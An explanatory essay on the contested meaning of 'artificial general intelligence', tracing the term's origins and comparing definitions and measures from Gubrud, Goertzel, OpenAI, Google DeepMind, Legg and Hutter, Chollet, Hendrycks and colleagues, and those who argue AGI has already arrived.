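# Why the term "artificial general intelligence" is contested, and the case for splitting it

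## Where the term came from and what it has meant

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that could do all or most of the intellectual tasks people do, at about the human level or above. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one kind of task, such as filtering spam or playing chess. Several of the largest AI companies name AGI as their goal. Some researchers think it already exists, and others think it is decades away. Investors, forecasters and governments plan for its arrival.

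No definition of AGI has won general acceptance, and the proposed definitions differ substantially. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that its new model Astra might be AGI or close to it. The science writer George Musser replied in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties. Some critics want to drop the term. Others want to split it into one question about what systems can do and another about what happens to society when people use them.

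### A paper about war and a book without a title

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which he wrote at the University of Maryland for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper discusses the balance between great powers once a country could completely automate its arms production. Gubrud worried most about self-replicating factories, but he thought advanced AI alone could create much the same danger.

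Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They need not be conscious or resemble a brain. His examples included organising a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The definition rested on his argument that people limit how much a country can produce and how hard it can fight, because they tire, make mistakes, go home and sometimes refuse to take part. A general substitute for the human brain would lift that limit, so how it worked inside hardly mattered for his purposes.

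AI researchers took no notice. The phrase came back around 2002, apparently independently. Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broad, human-level AI. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew would be too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. He heard about Gubrud's paper a few years later.

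The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using a rival term, "strong AI", which Goertzel disliked for two reasons. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted the people who had built existing systems such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which played chess very well. Philosophers also used "strong AI" in John Searle's sense, to mean the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Another attraction of "general intelligence" was that it echoed the "g factor" in psychology, which IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel acknowledged that his own term was flawed too, because no real intelligence is totally general and nobody is quite sure what intelligence means.

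In *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), a book that Goertzel dates to 2005, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that they were giving a name to a body of work that had none. This work aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term, while most of the field worked on specialised programs. Goertzel told Musser that people in the 1990s "thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines. So the term began as a name for the work of a small and rather embattled group. The writer Jasmine Sun collected more than twenty definitions in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* (2025), including the book's own, which the editors introduced with the words "loosely speaking". That definition requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about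 when its makers built it.

Nearly two decades later, Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, conceded that AGI still had no broadly accepted precise definition, only several related meanings. He argued that this need not be a practical problem, since biologists have no precise definition of life either and still study viruses. This seems right as a defence of a research programme. By 2023, however, a number of people wanted to announce the date on which AGI was achieved, and the argument is less help to them.

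### From research banner to company mission

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition dropped self-understanding and added paid work. According to Sun's timeline, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had already proposed a test based on work in 2005. His "employment test" would replace the Turing test and measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. But OpenAI also made a commitment that depended on the term. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping, typically when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A commercial agreement with Microsoft later depended on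 the term as well.

OpenAI's wording has changed over time. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the company's founders, replaced "highly autonomous systems" with "automated systems" in *The OpenAI Mission*, their post explaining its new legal structure. Sam Altman (2023), the chief executive, later kept the mission in *Planning for AGI and beyond* but changed the definition to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". He may have meant the same thing, but a system could be smarter than any person and still not outperform humans at most valuable work, because so much of that work is physical, such as lifting patients, laying pipes or cooking. In 2025 he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and offered a less demanding definition, a system that handles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still gives AGI as the mission,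 but he uses the word only twice and does not define it. heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), interpreted the document as a turn away from AGI and towards questions of power.

People at Google DeepMind have defined AGI differently. Meredith Morris and colleagues there, in a 2023 paper that also proposes graded levels of AGI, described it as a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks". Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, told the newsletter Big Technology in early 2026 that AGI must exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". Asked about Altman's wish to say that AGI had already gone by, he objected to turning AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain" and said there had always been a scientific definition. In February he told a summit in New Delhi that his own definition had never changed, as Asia Business Daily reported in *DeepMind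 CEO* (2026). That may well be true, but his claim that there has always been a scientific definition is hard to reconcile with the history of the term or with the 2023 paper from his own company.

François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, rejects the economic approach. He argues that skill at particular tasks is a poor guide to intelligence because a system can acquire it through enough training. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system uses what it already knows and the experience it gets to learn new skills. He also denied that general intelligence is something a system either has or lacks.

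The table lists seven of these formulations. The wordings from Goertzel and Pennachin, Google DeepMind and Chollet are as Sun quotes them.

| Who and when | Core wording | What it measures | Which humans | Which tasks | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" | Ability to replace human brains in operations | Humans in general | Essentially any phase of industry or war | Partly: flying aircraft, running mines |
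| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2000s | "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" | Breadth, learning, some self-understanding | None named | Open-ended, including unforeseen problems | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2018 | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Performance at work, with high autonomy | "Humans", unspecified | Most work with economic value | Not excluded |
| Altman, 2023 | "generally smarter than humans" | Intelligence, with no yardstick given | "Humans", unspecified | None named | Not stated |
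| Google DeepMind researchers, 2023 | "at least as capable as a human at most tasks" | Performance on tasks | "A human"; skilled adults in the graded version | Most tasks | Excluded in the graded version |
| Hassabis, to Big Technology, 2026 | "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" | Completeness of the cognitive range | Humans in general | Every cognitive capability | Not stated |
| Chollet, 2019 (defining intelligence) | "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" | Efficiency of learning | None: a spectrum | Any stated scope | Not stated |

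A system that does nearly all desk work better than a typical professional, but cannot steer a robot and forgets by Monday everything it learned the week before, would probably count as AGI under the Google DeepMind sentence taken alone. Under OpenAI's 2018 wording, whether it counts depends on how much of the economy's valuable work is done at a desk. Gubrud would want to see it fly the airplane. Hassabis would have to reject it because people learn from experience and it doesn't retain what it learns. Chollet would ask how quickly it picks up a skill it wasn't trained on.

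People use "AGI" to refer to both the breadth of a system's abilities and their level. Musser treats these as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) count eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, its capacity to learn any task through training, and its performance on tasks it wasn't trained on. They warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which people believe they share a goal because they use the same familiar word. They don't claim that contested words are always bad. Scholars also dispute what privacy and fairness mean, and those disputes can show which values are in conflict.

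In *agi (disambiguation)* (2025), Sun sees definitions drifting over the decades towards what is measurable, practical and achievable, and away from consciousness, agency or the ability to generalise to any new task. Some critics suspect that companies are lowering the standard to match their products. A more innocent explanation, compatible with the first, is that laboratories can score performance on a task but have no agreed way to score self-understanding.

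### Three kinds of definition

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort the definitions into three kinds in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025). One kind is based on a system's internals, meaning whether it reasons, plans, acquires skills and understands causes the way people do. Goertzel and Pennachin's criterion of self-understanding is of this kind. Nobody can observe such things directly, so researchers rely on outward signs. The most famous example is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is human. Engineers keep finding ways to pass tests of this sort without producing the internals the tests were meant to detect.

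By far the most common definitions are based on how a system behaves under controlled conditions. In practice they rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For instance, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus uses exam problems in mathematics, physics and computer science to judge whether machine intelligence has reached parity with human intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor object that developers will tune their systems to the benchmark, and that a system with a high score may not be useful.

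Other definitions are based on AI's effect on the world. The plainest example is "transformative AI", a term Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy introduced for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor also put OpenAI's 2018 wording in this group, although "systems that outperform humans" at first sounds like a description of machines.

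Their example is a medical researcher, whose job includes running large experiments on people. Whether an AI system may do so is for society to decide, and they think society should and will refuse. As long as it does, no system can do the researcher's job, let alone outperform the researcher, however capable it is. By extension, the same model might meet the definition for this job in a country that permits such experiments and fail to meet it in one that doesn't.

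A defender of OpenAI could answer that "outperform" means "would outperform, if allowed". That makes the definition a claim about the machine again, but somebody has to test the claim, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any laboratory can imitate the mess of real work well enough to do it. The definition does depend partly on the machine, since a pocket calculator would fail it under any laws. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they say that it describes no property of an AI system at all. Their more careful claim, that it has "at least as much" to do with how people change their organisations around AI, is easier to defend.

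### Capability, deployment and social effects

The medical example combines several things that need separate names. Capability is what a system can do on specified tasks under stated conditions, such as drafting a sound trial plan when given a disease and a candidate drug. Deployment is using the system for real work, as when a hospital has it draft plans for its trials. Social effects are the changes in jobs, growth, security or institutions that result from using AI, such as faster drug approval or fewer jobs for trial managers. Diffusion, which comes between a first deployment and effects on that scale, is the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, with the retraining and rule changes this requires.

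Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the environment. Power depends on the access people give a system. They illustrate the distinction with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability. It also includes ordering materials and directing experiments, which require someone to give the system an account and a budget.

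Capability is also uneven. Researchers call a system jagged when it is far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. Sun notes that AI discovered wholly new proteins before it could count the r's in "strawberry". In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, Hassabis called the models of the time "very strong in some things" and "surprisingly weak and flawed" in others, and said one would want an AGI to be consistent across all cognitive tasks.

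Jaggedness is a bigger problem for some definitions of AGI than for others. If AGI means matching people at most tasks, a jagged system can qualify while still making mistakes that no child would make. If it means matching them at all tasks, a system can't qualify until its weakest skill reaches human level, and by then it will be far beyond human level at nearly everything else. Goertzel dislikes the phrase "human-level AGI" for this reason and prefers "human-capable", meaning at least as good as people in every major respect. Gubrud expected something similar in 1997, when he wrote that real AI systems would probably be only roughly like humans and would develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

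## The view that AGI is a measurable property of a system

Some researchers think generality is a property that a system has to some degree, and that the dispute over the term will shrink once somebody works out exactly how to measure it. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, has worked on measuring it for about twenty years. He helped write a mathematical measure in 2007, a scheme of levels in 2023 and a testing framework in 2026. Chollet published a rival measure in 2019, and in 2025 a group of 33 authors borrowed one from the psychology of human intelligence.

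### Reward across every environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they had in common. Many definitions described a person pursuing goals in unpredictable surroundings. Legg and Hutter condensed this into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then defined each part mathematically.

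In their model, an agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The reward is a number between 0 and 1. One of their examples is a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for a larger one. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will stay at the bottom. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn which actions bring rewards by trying them. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, puzzle or problem fits this pattern. They also require that the total reward in an environment never exceeds 1, which puts all environments on the same scale.

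The agent's result in one environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Combining the results is harder, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. They measure the complexity of an environment, K, by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, since a short program can print them, whereas a long irregular string usually needs a program about as long as itself. Every extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is then

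Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where μ stands for an environment, V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in it, and the sum runs over all the environments that a computer program can describe.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 bits and 5 bits. Their weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25 and 2^(−5) = 0.03125. An agent that expects a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.03125, or about 0.228. An agent that expects 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.03125, or about 0.153. The second agent has the higher unweighted average, 0.7 against 0.5, but it scores lower because it does worse in the simple environment, which has eight times the weight.

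Specialized systems do badly on this measure. Chess is a complicated environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Hutter, scores highest. It considers every environment it might be in, treats the simpler ones as more probable, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

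Nobody can compute an agent's universal intelligence, because finding K requires showing that no shorter program does the same job. Some candidate programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Hutter knew this and defended their definition by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Strictly, a sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, and nobody can check for every kind. But if mathematicians defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter concluded that researchers should define the concept as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests of it. This is a good argument, and it also counts against defining AGI by a fixed benchmark.

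They suggested a practical test in which the tester generates random programs to serve as environments, runs the agent in each, and weights the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to develop such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that estimates can approach the true value, but no one can know how close they are.

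An approximate test still depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. If a different language needed 5 bits for the first environment in the example and 2 bits for the second, the two agents would score about 0.053 and 0.241, and their order would reverse. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language was simple. They said nobody had found an elegant solution.

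Critics have also questioned the preference for simple environments. Legg and Hutter base it on Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that IQ tests reward the same preference. The correct way to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is with 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Describing a hospital ward, for example, would take a very long program, and every ten extra bits cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, so an agent could run the ward superbly and gain almost nothing in its score. A defender could answer that an agent good at finding simple regularities will do well on the ward too. That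 may be true, but it is an empirical claim that the formula can't establish.

The scale also has no mark for human level, which makes it hard to use for deciding whether a machine is AGI. Legg and Hutter did not know where a person would fall on it. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, instead uses the theory to describe a continuum that runs through human-level AGI and on to superintelligence, with the ideal agent at the far end.

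### Skill against the cost of acquiring it

Legg and Hutter wrote that being able to solve a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence is closer to how fast one adapts. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, goes further by accounting for a system's priors, meaning the knowledge built into it. His measure compares the skill a system gains with its priors and its experience, meaning the practice it gets. It also accounts for how far the test situations differ from those the system practised on.

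If two programs with the same starting knowledge learn an unfamiliar card game and end up winning equally often, a test of skill would score them the same, even if one had played fifty games and the other fifty million. By Chollet's measure, the program that played fifty games would be far more intelligent, and one would expect it to cope better if the rules changed.

He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence" and rejects it alone as a measure because developers can produce it by writing the solution into the program or training the program on an enormous number of cases. With unlimited priors or unlimited experience, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks while hardly generalising at all.

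*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the measure simply as the speed at which a system acquires skill, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed to do so. Chollet's own version uses algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that K comes from, so nobody can compute it exactly either. His ARC-AGI puzzles are a practical substitute. Each shows a few examples of an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to a new case.

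The two measures differ most in how they treat prior knowledge. An agent that came with ready-made solutions to thousands of simple environments would score very well on Legg and Hutter's measure, regardless of how it got them, while Chollet's would discount them all. The measures also differ in scope. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure independent of any species or culture, whereas Chollet thinks intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that it makes sense to compare a general AI with people.

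*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, contains the natural objection. One speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of it. The other had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process.

It is also hard to say how much of a large language model's vast training text counts as experience with a particular puzzle. The same problem arises with people, since an adult who solves a puzzle about shapes has spent decades looking at objects.

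An employer might object that if a system does the accounts correctly, it doesn't matter whether it learned from fifty examples or fifty million. The best reply on Chollet's behalf is probably that it will matter when the tax rules change. That reply is convincing for work that keeps changing, but rather less so for stable work.

### Levels of performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes AGI as "at least as capable as a human at most tasks". It classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare the paper's scheme to the standard levels of driving automation, which run from no automation to a car that needs no driver.

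The scheme is a grid that classifies systems by performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the thresholds. A Competent system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system at the 90th and a Virtuoso system at the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Below these are Emerging systems, roughly on a par with an unskilled person, and a level for no AI at all. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is a Virtuoso narrow AI. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

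Autonomy has a separate scale, from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally an agent that acts by itself. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people decide how much to allow. A hospital could use a system with Expert capability purely as a consultant, and the system would be no less capable. OpenAI's 2018 definition, which refers to "highly autonomous systems", conflates capability with autonomy.

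Morris and colleagues also hold that a system reaches a level if it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it to do them. They argue that requiring deployment would bring in legal, social and ethical obstacles unrelated to the system's capabilities. This principle handles the case of the medical researcher whose experiments society won't hand over to a machine, because the machine's level depends on how well it would run them. But the principle doesn't explain how to find that out without letting the machine run any.

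According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the grid because it classes every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between narrow and general. Morris and colleagues could accept either change without giving up anything important, since the grid is meant to separate depth from breadth.

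The phrase "most tasks" is harder to repair. Nobody has a list of all tasks, and the count depends on how one divides them. Writing a sonnet and writing a limerick could be one task or two. This vagueness may explain why readers disagree about what the paper concluded. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that systems of around 2024 reach only Emerging AGI, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) states that Morris and colleagues classed current systems as Competent narrow AI. Both could be right about the same chatbot if it writes short essays as well as a typical skilled adult and does most other things less well, but readers shouldn't have to work that out for themselves.

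### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues supply a list of tasks. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they score systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics.

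The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many mental tests and studying which scores go together. The theory has a general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist and one of the 33 authors, lists 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) recounts that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score.

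| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
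| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotating it | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy a passage against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

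GPT-5 scored 57%, 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 couldn't do at all in this assessment, and thirteen came from mathematics and reasoning. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so its score is no guide to what current systems would get, though *A minimal dynamical model* still takes its figures for a frontier model from their table.

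A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for long-term memory storage would score 90%, because each domain is worth 10%. It could still use everything it learned in training, but its users would have to explain their project again each morning. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case themselves and call the condition "amnesia". They say that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside it.

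They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If that is right, the domain scores shouldn't be added up, because a sum lets strong domains make up for weak ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes this objection to averaging (and gives GPT-5 58%, one point more than the table does). One alternative is to multiply the ten domain scores together and take the tenth root. The system with amnesia would then score zero, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would too, and the measure would show no progress between them.

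The weights inside the domains are also open to question. One of the ten speed tests, drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, counts for 1% of the total score, the same as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as two abilities, while McGrew's list of 16 abilities treats them as one. Long-term memory therefore makes up a fifth of the score, when it might have made up a tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings could be reasonable.

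*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives a mixed assessment of the definition. Psychologists fixed the structure of the theory before the dispute about AGI began, so nobody can quietly drop the domains that a favourite model fails. This protects the definition against the suspicion that companies lower the standard to fit their products. But the weights, the adaptation of the tests and the question of who certifies a result came later, and the theory's long record doesn't support decisions about them. The definition also leaves unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

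In 2007, Legg and Hutter objected to giving machines human intelligence tests. These tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker isn't a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for people, but a machine could be such a collection and earn a respectable IQ while being "next to useless" at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection by specifying tasks in their definition rather than a fixed set of questions. Examiners can therefore rephrase questions, use new ones and switch to better tests when these appear, which makes cheating harder. But people then have to mark the systems by hand, and two examiners may arrive at different totals. It is also uncertain whether abilities that are correlated in people are correlated in machines.

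### Ten faculties and no total

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Morris. They name the proposals by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues as earlier efforts, and say that existing efforts neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare systems robustly with people.

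They also divide cognition into ten parts, but different ones. Eight are basic: perception, the generation of outputs such as speech or movement, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight. Mathematics is not a separate part. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

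Burnell and colleagues want to test systems on private tasks that an independent party has checked, and to give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions. They would score each faculty as the percentage of people the system beats, and would not combine the scores into a total. A system that falls below the median person in even one faculty has a significant weakness, so the system with amnesia would have one however well it scored elsewhere. They don't say which set of scores would make a system AGI. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need "further scrutiny" before anyone drew conclusions.

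The meaning of "human level" depends on which people a system is compared with. The sample is meant to represent adults who have at least finished secondary school. *Levels of AGI* measures a system against skilled adults, so a program that writes software is compared with programmers. Because most adults can't program, a system could beat nine-tenths of a representative sample at programming and still be worse than the median programmer. For Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% represents a person who has mastered every dimension they test, a standard that a great many well-educated adults must fall short of.

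Hendrycks and colleagues also disagree with Burnell and colleagues about what counts as part of the system. Suppose an assistant has no lasting memory but keeps a file of notes, which it reads before every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of such arrangements. They call it "capability contortions" when developers use a model's strength to cover a weakness, such as giving it a huge amount of text each time because it can't retain any, or connecting it to a search engine because it invents facts. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and credit what it achieves however it does so. They would therefore rate the assistant's memory as equal to a person's if the notes let it remember as well as people do.

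Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software around it, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A history test also reveals little about a system's memory for historical events if the system can search the internet. They recommend deciding which tools to allow for each test and giving the human participants the same ones. That seems sensible, but somebody has to decide what counts as the system before anyone can measure it. The decision could completely change the result for memory, the domain where GPT-5 scored zero.

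So far the framework is a plan. The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They were working with academics to fill those gaps.

### Social effects stay outside the definition

None of these proposals includes jobs, economic growth or adoption in its definition of AGI. Legg and Hutter define intelligence using only an agent and its environments, and Chollet defines it using only a learner and its tasks. Morris and colleagues exclude deployment from their definition on principle.

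Hendrycks and colleagues are the most explicit, writing that their score is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion". They reject defining AGI by $100 billion in profit, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered doing, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They use a separate name, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. Burnell and colleagues warn that cognitive tests do not replace testing a system on the work it is meant to do. They add that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice.

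*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Language models mostly drafted the report, under human direction, for the research organisation RAND. Its main definition of AGI is close to OpenAI's from 2018, and the report treats this definition as being about measurable performance on tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, put OpenAI's wording among the definitions based on effects. So a definition that mentions economically valuable work can be classified as being about either performance or effects.

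Defining AGI without reference to its social effects leaves people free to investigate those effects. Genewein and colleagues think AGI could change society radically, or could turn out to be a "normal technology" with no more impact than the internet or smartphones. If AGI meant AI that transforms society, the second possibility would be a contradiction.

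## The view that AGI has already arrived

GPT-5 was a little over halfway to AGI on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Others have concluded from the same systems, or from much weaker ones, that AGI is already here. The early statement of this view that critics still argue with is *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford.

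### General but not very good

They were writing about the first versions of ChatGPT and its rivals, and they admitted that these systems invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. In their view, such faults reflect a system's performance, not its generality. They compared the models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable computer from 1945. Later machines improved on everything except its generality, but ENIAC still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it to do things its predecessors could not.

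They listed five ways in which the models were general: topics, tasks, kinds of input, languages, and "instructability". The last is the most important to their argument. A user can describe a new task, or show a few examples of it, and the model will attempt it without further training. One of their examples is asking for "equiantonyms", an invented word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A narrow system such as Deep Blue can do only the tasks its engineers chose in advance, but users can give a language model tasks that its designers never thought of.

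Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that he thinks training on text has this effect because a model must learn a great deal about the world, as well as grammar, to predict the next word well. He therefore thinks mastering language makes almost everything else possible. He grants that people are different, since someone who loses language to brain damage can still play chess.

On this view, even a very weak model can qualify as AGI. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, suggests that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was perhaps general but weak. Agüera y Arcas says something similar: "We got AGI when we started to have language." The view is consistent, but it sets a rather low bar for AGI. Someone told that a machine is AGI in this sense learns very little about whether it can run a laboratory.

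Agüera y Arcas and Norvig divided their critics' objections into two kinds. An empirical objection is that a certain method won't work, and a system that works refutes it. A prescriptive objection is that a system must also be built in a certain way, whatever it can do. They rejected the second kind, and said that if something unintelligent passes a test, researchers should improve the test. Marcus replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), recalling that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, apparently thought in the 1960s that a summer's work would solve computer vision. That example is a good reason to distrust forecasts, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were mostly describing systems that anyone could already try.

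### Judging machines as people judge each other

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case in *Nature* in February 2026. Two of the four are philosophers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.
2. Individual people have general intelligence, although none of them is free of error or good at everything. A machine therefore needn't be either.
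3. People infer each other's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head. The same evidence should count for machines.
4. The best language models now behave in ways that would more than satisfy us in a person.
5. So, by reasonable standards, AGI exists.

For the fourth step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in their university's account of the article. The lowest tier is adequate conversation. In a March 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The middle tier includes winning gold medals in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that the models have reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third.

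They also answer a long list of objections. They argue that people have false memories, much as models make things up, and that intelligence doesn't require a body, since we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. They respond to the complaint that models need far more data than a child does by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. They agree that models don't set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question.

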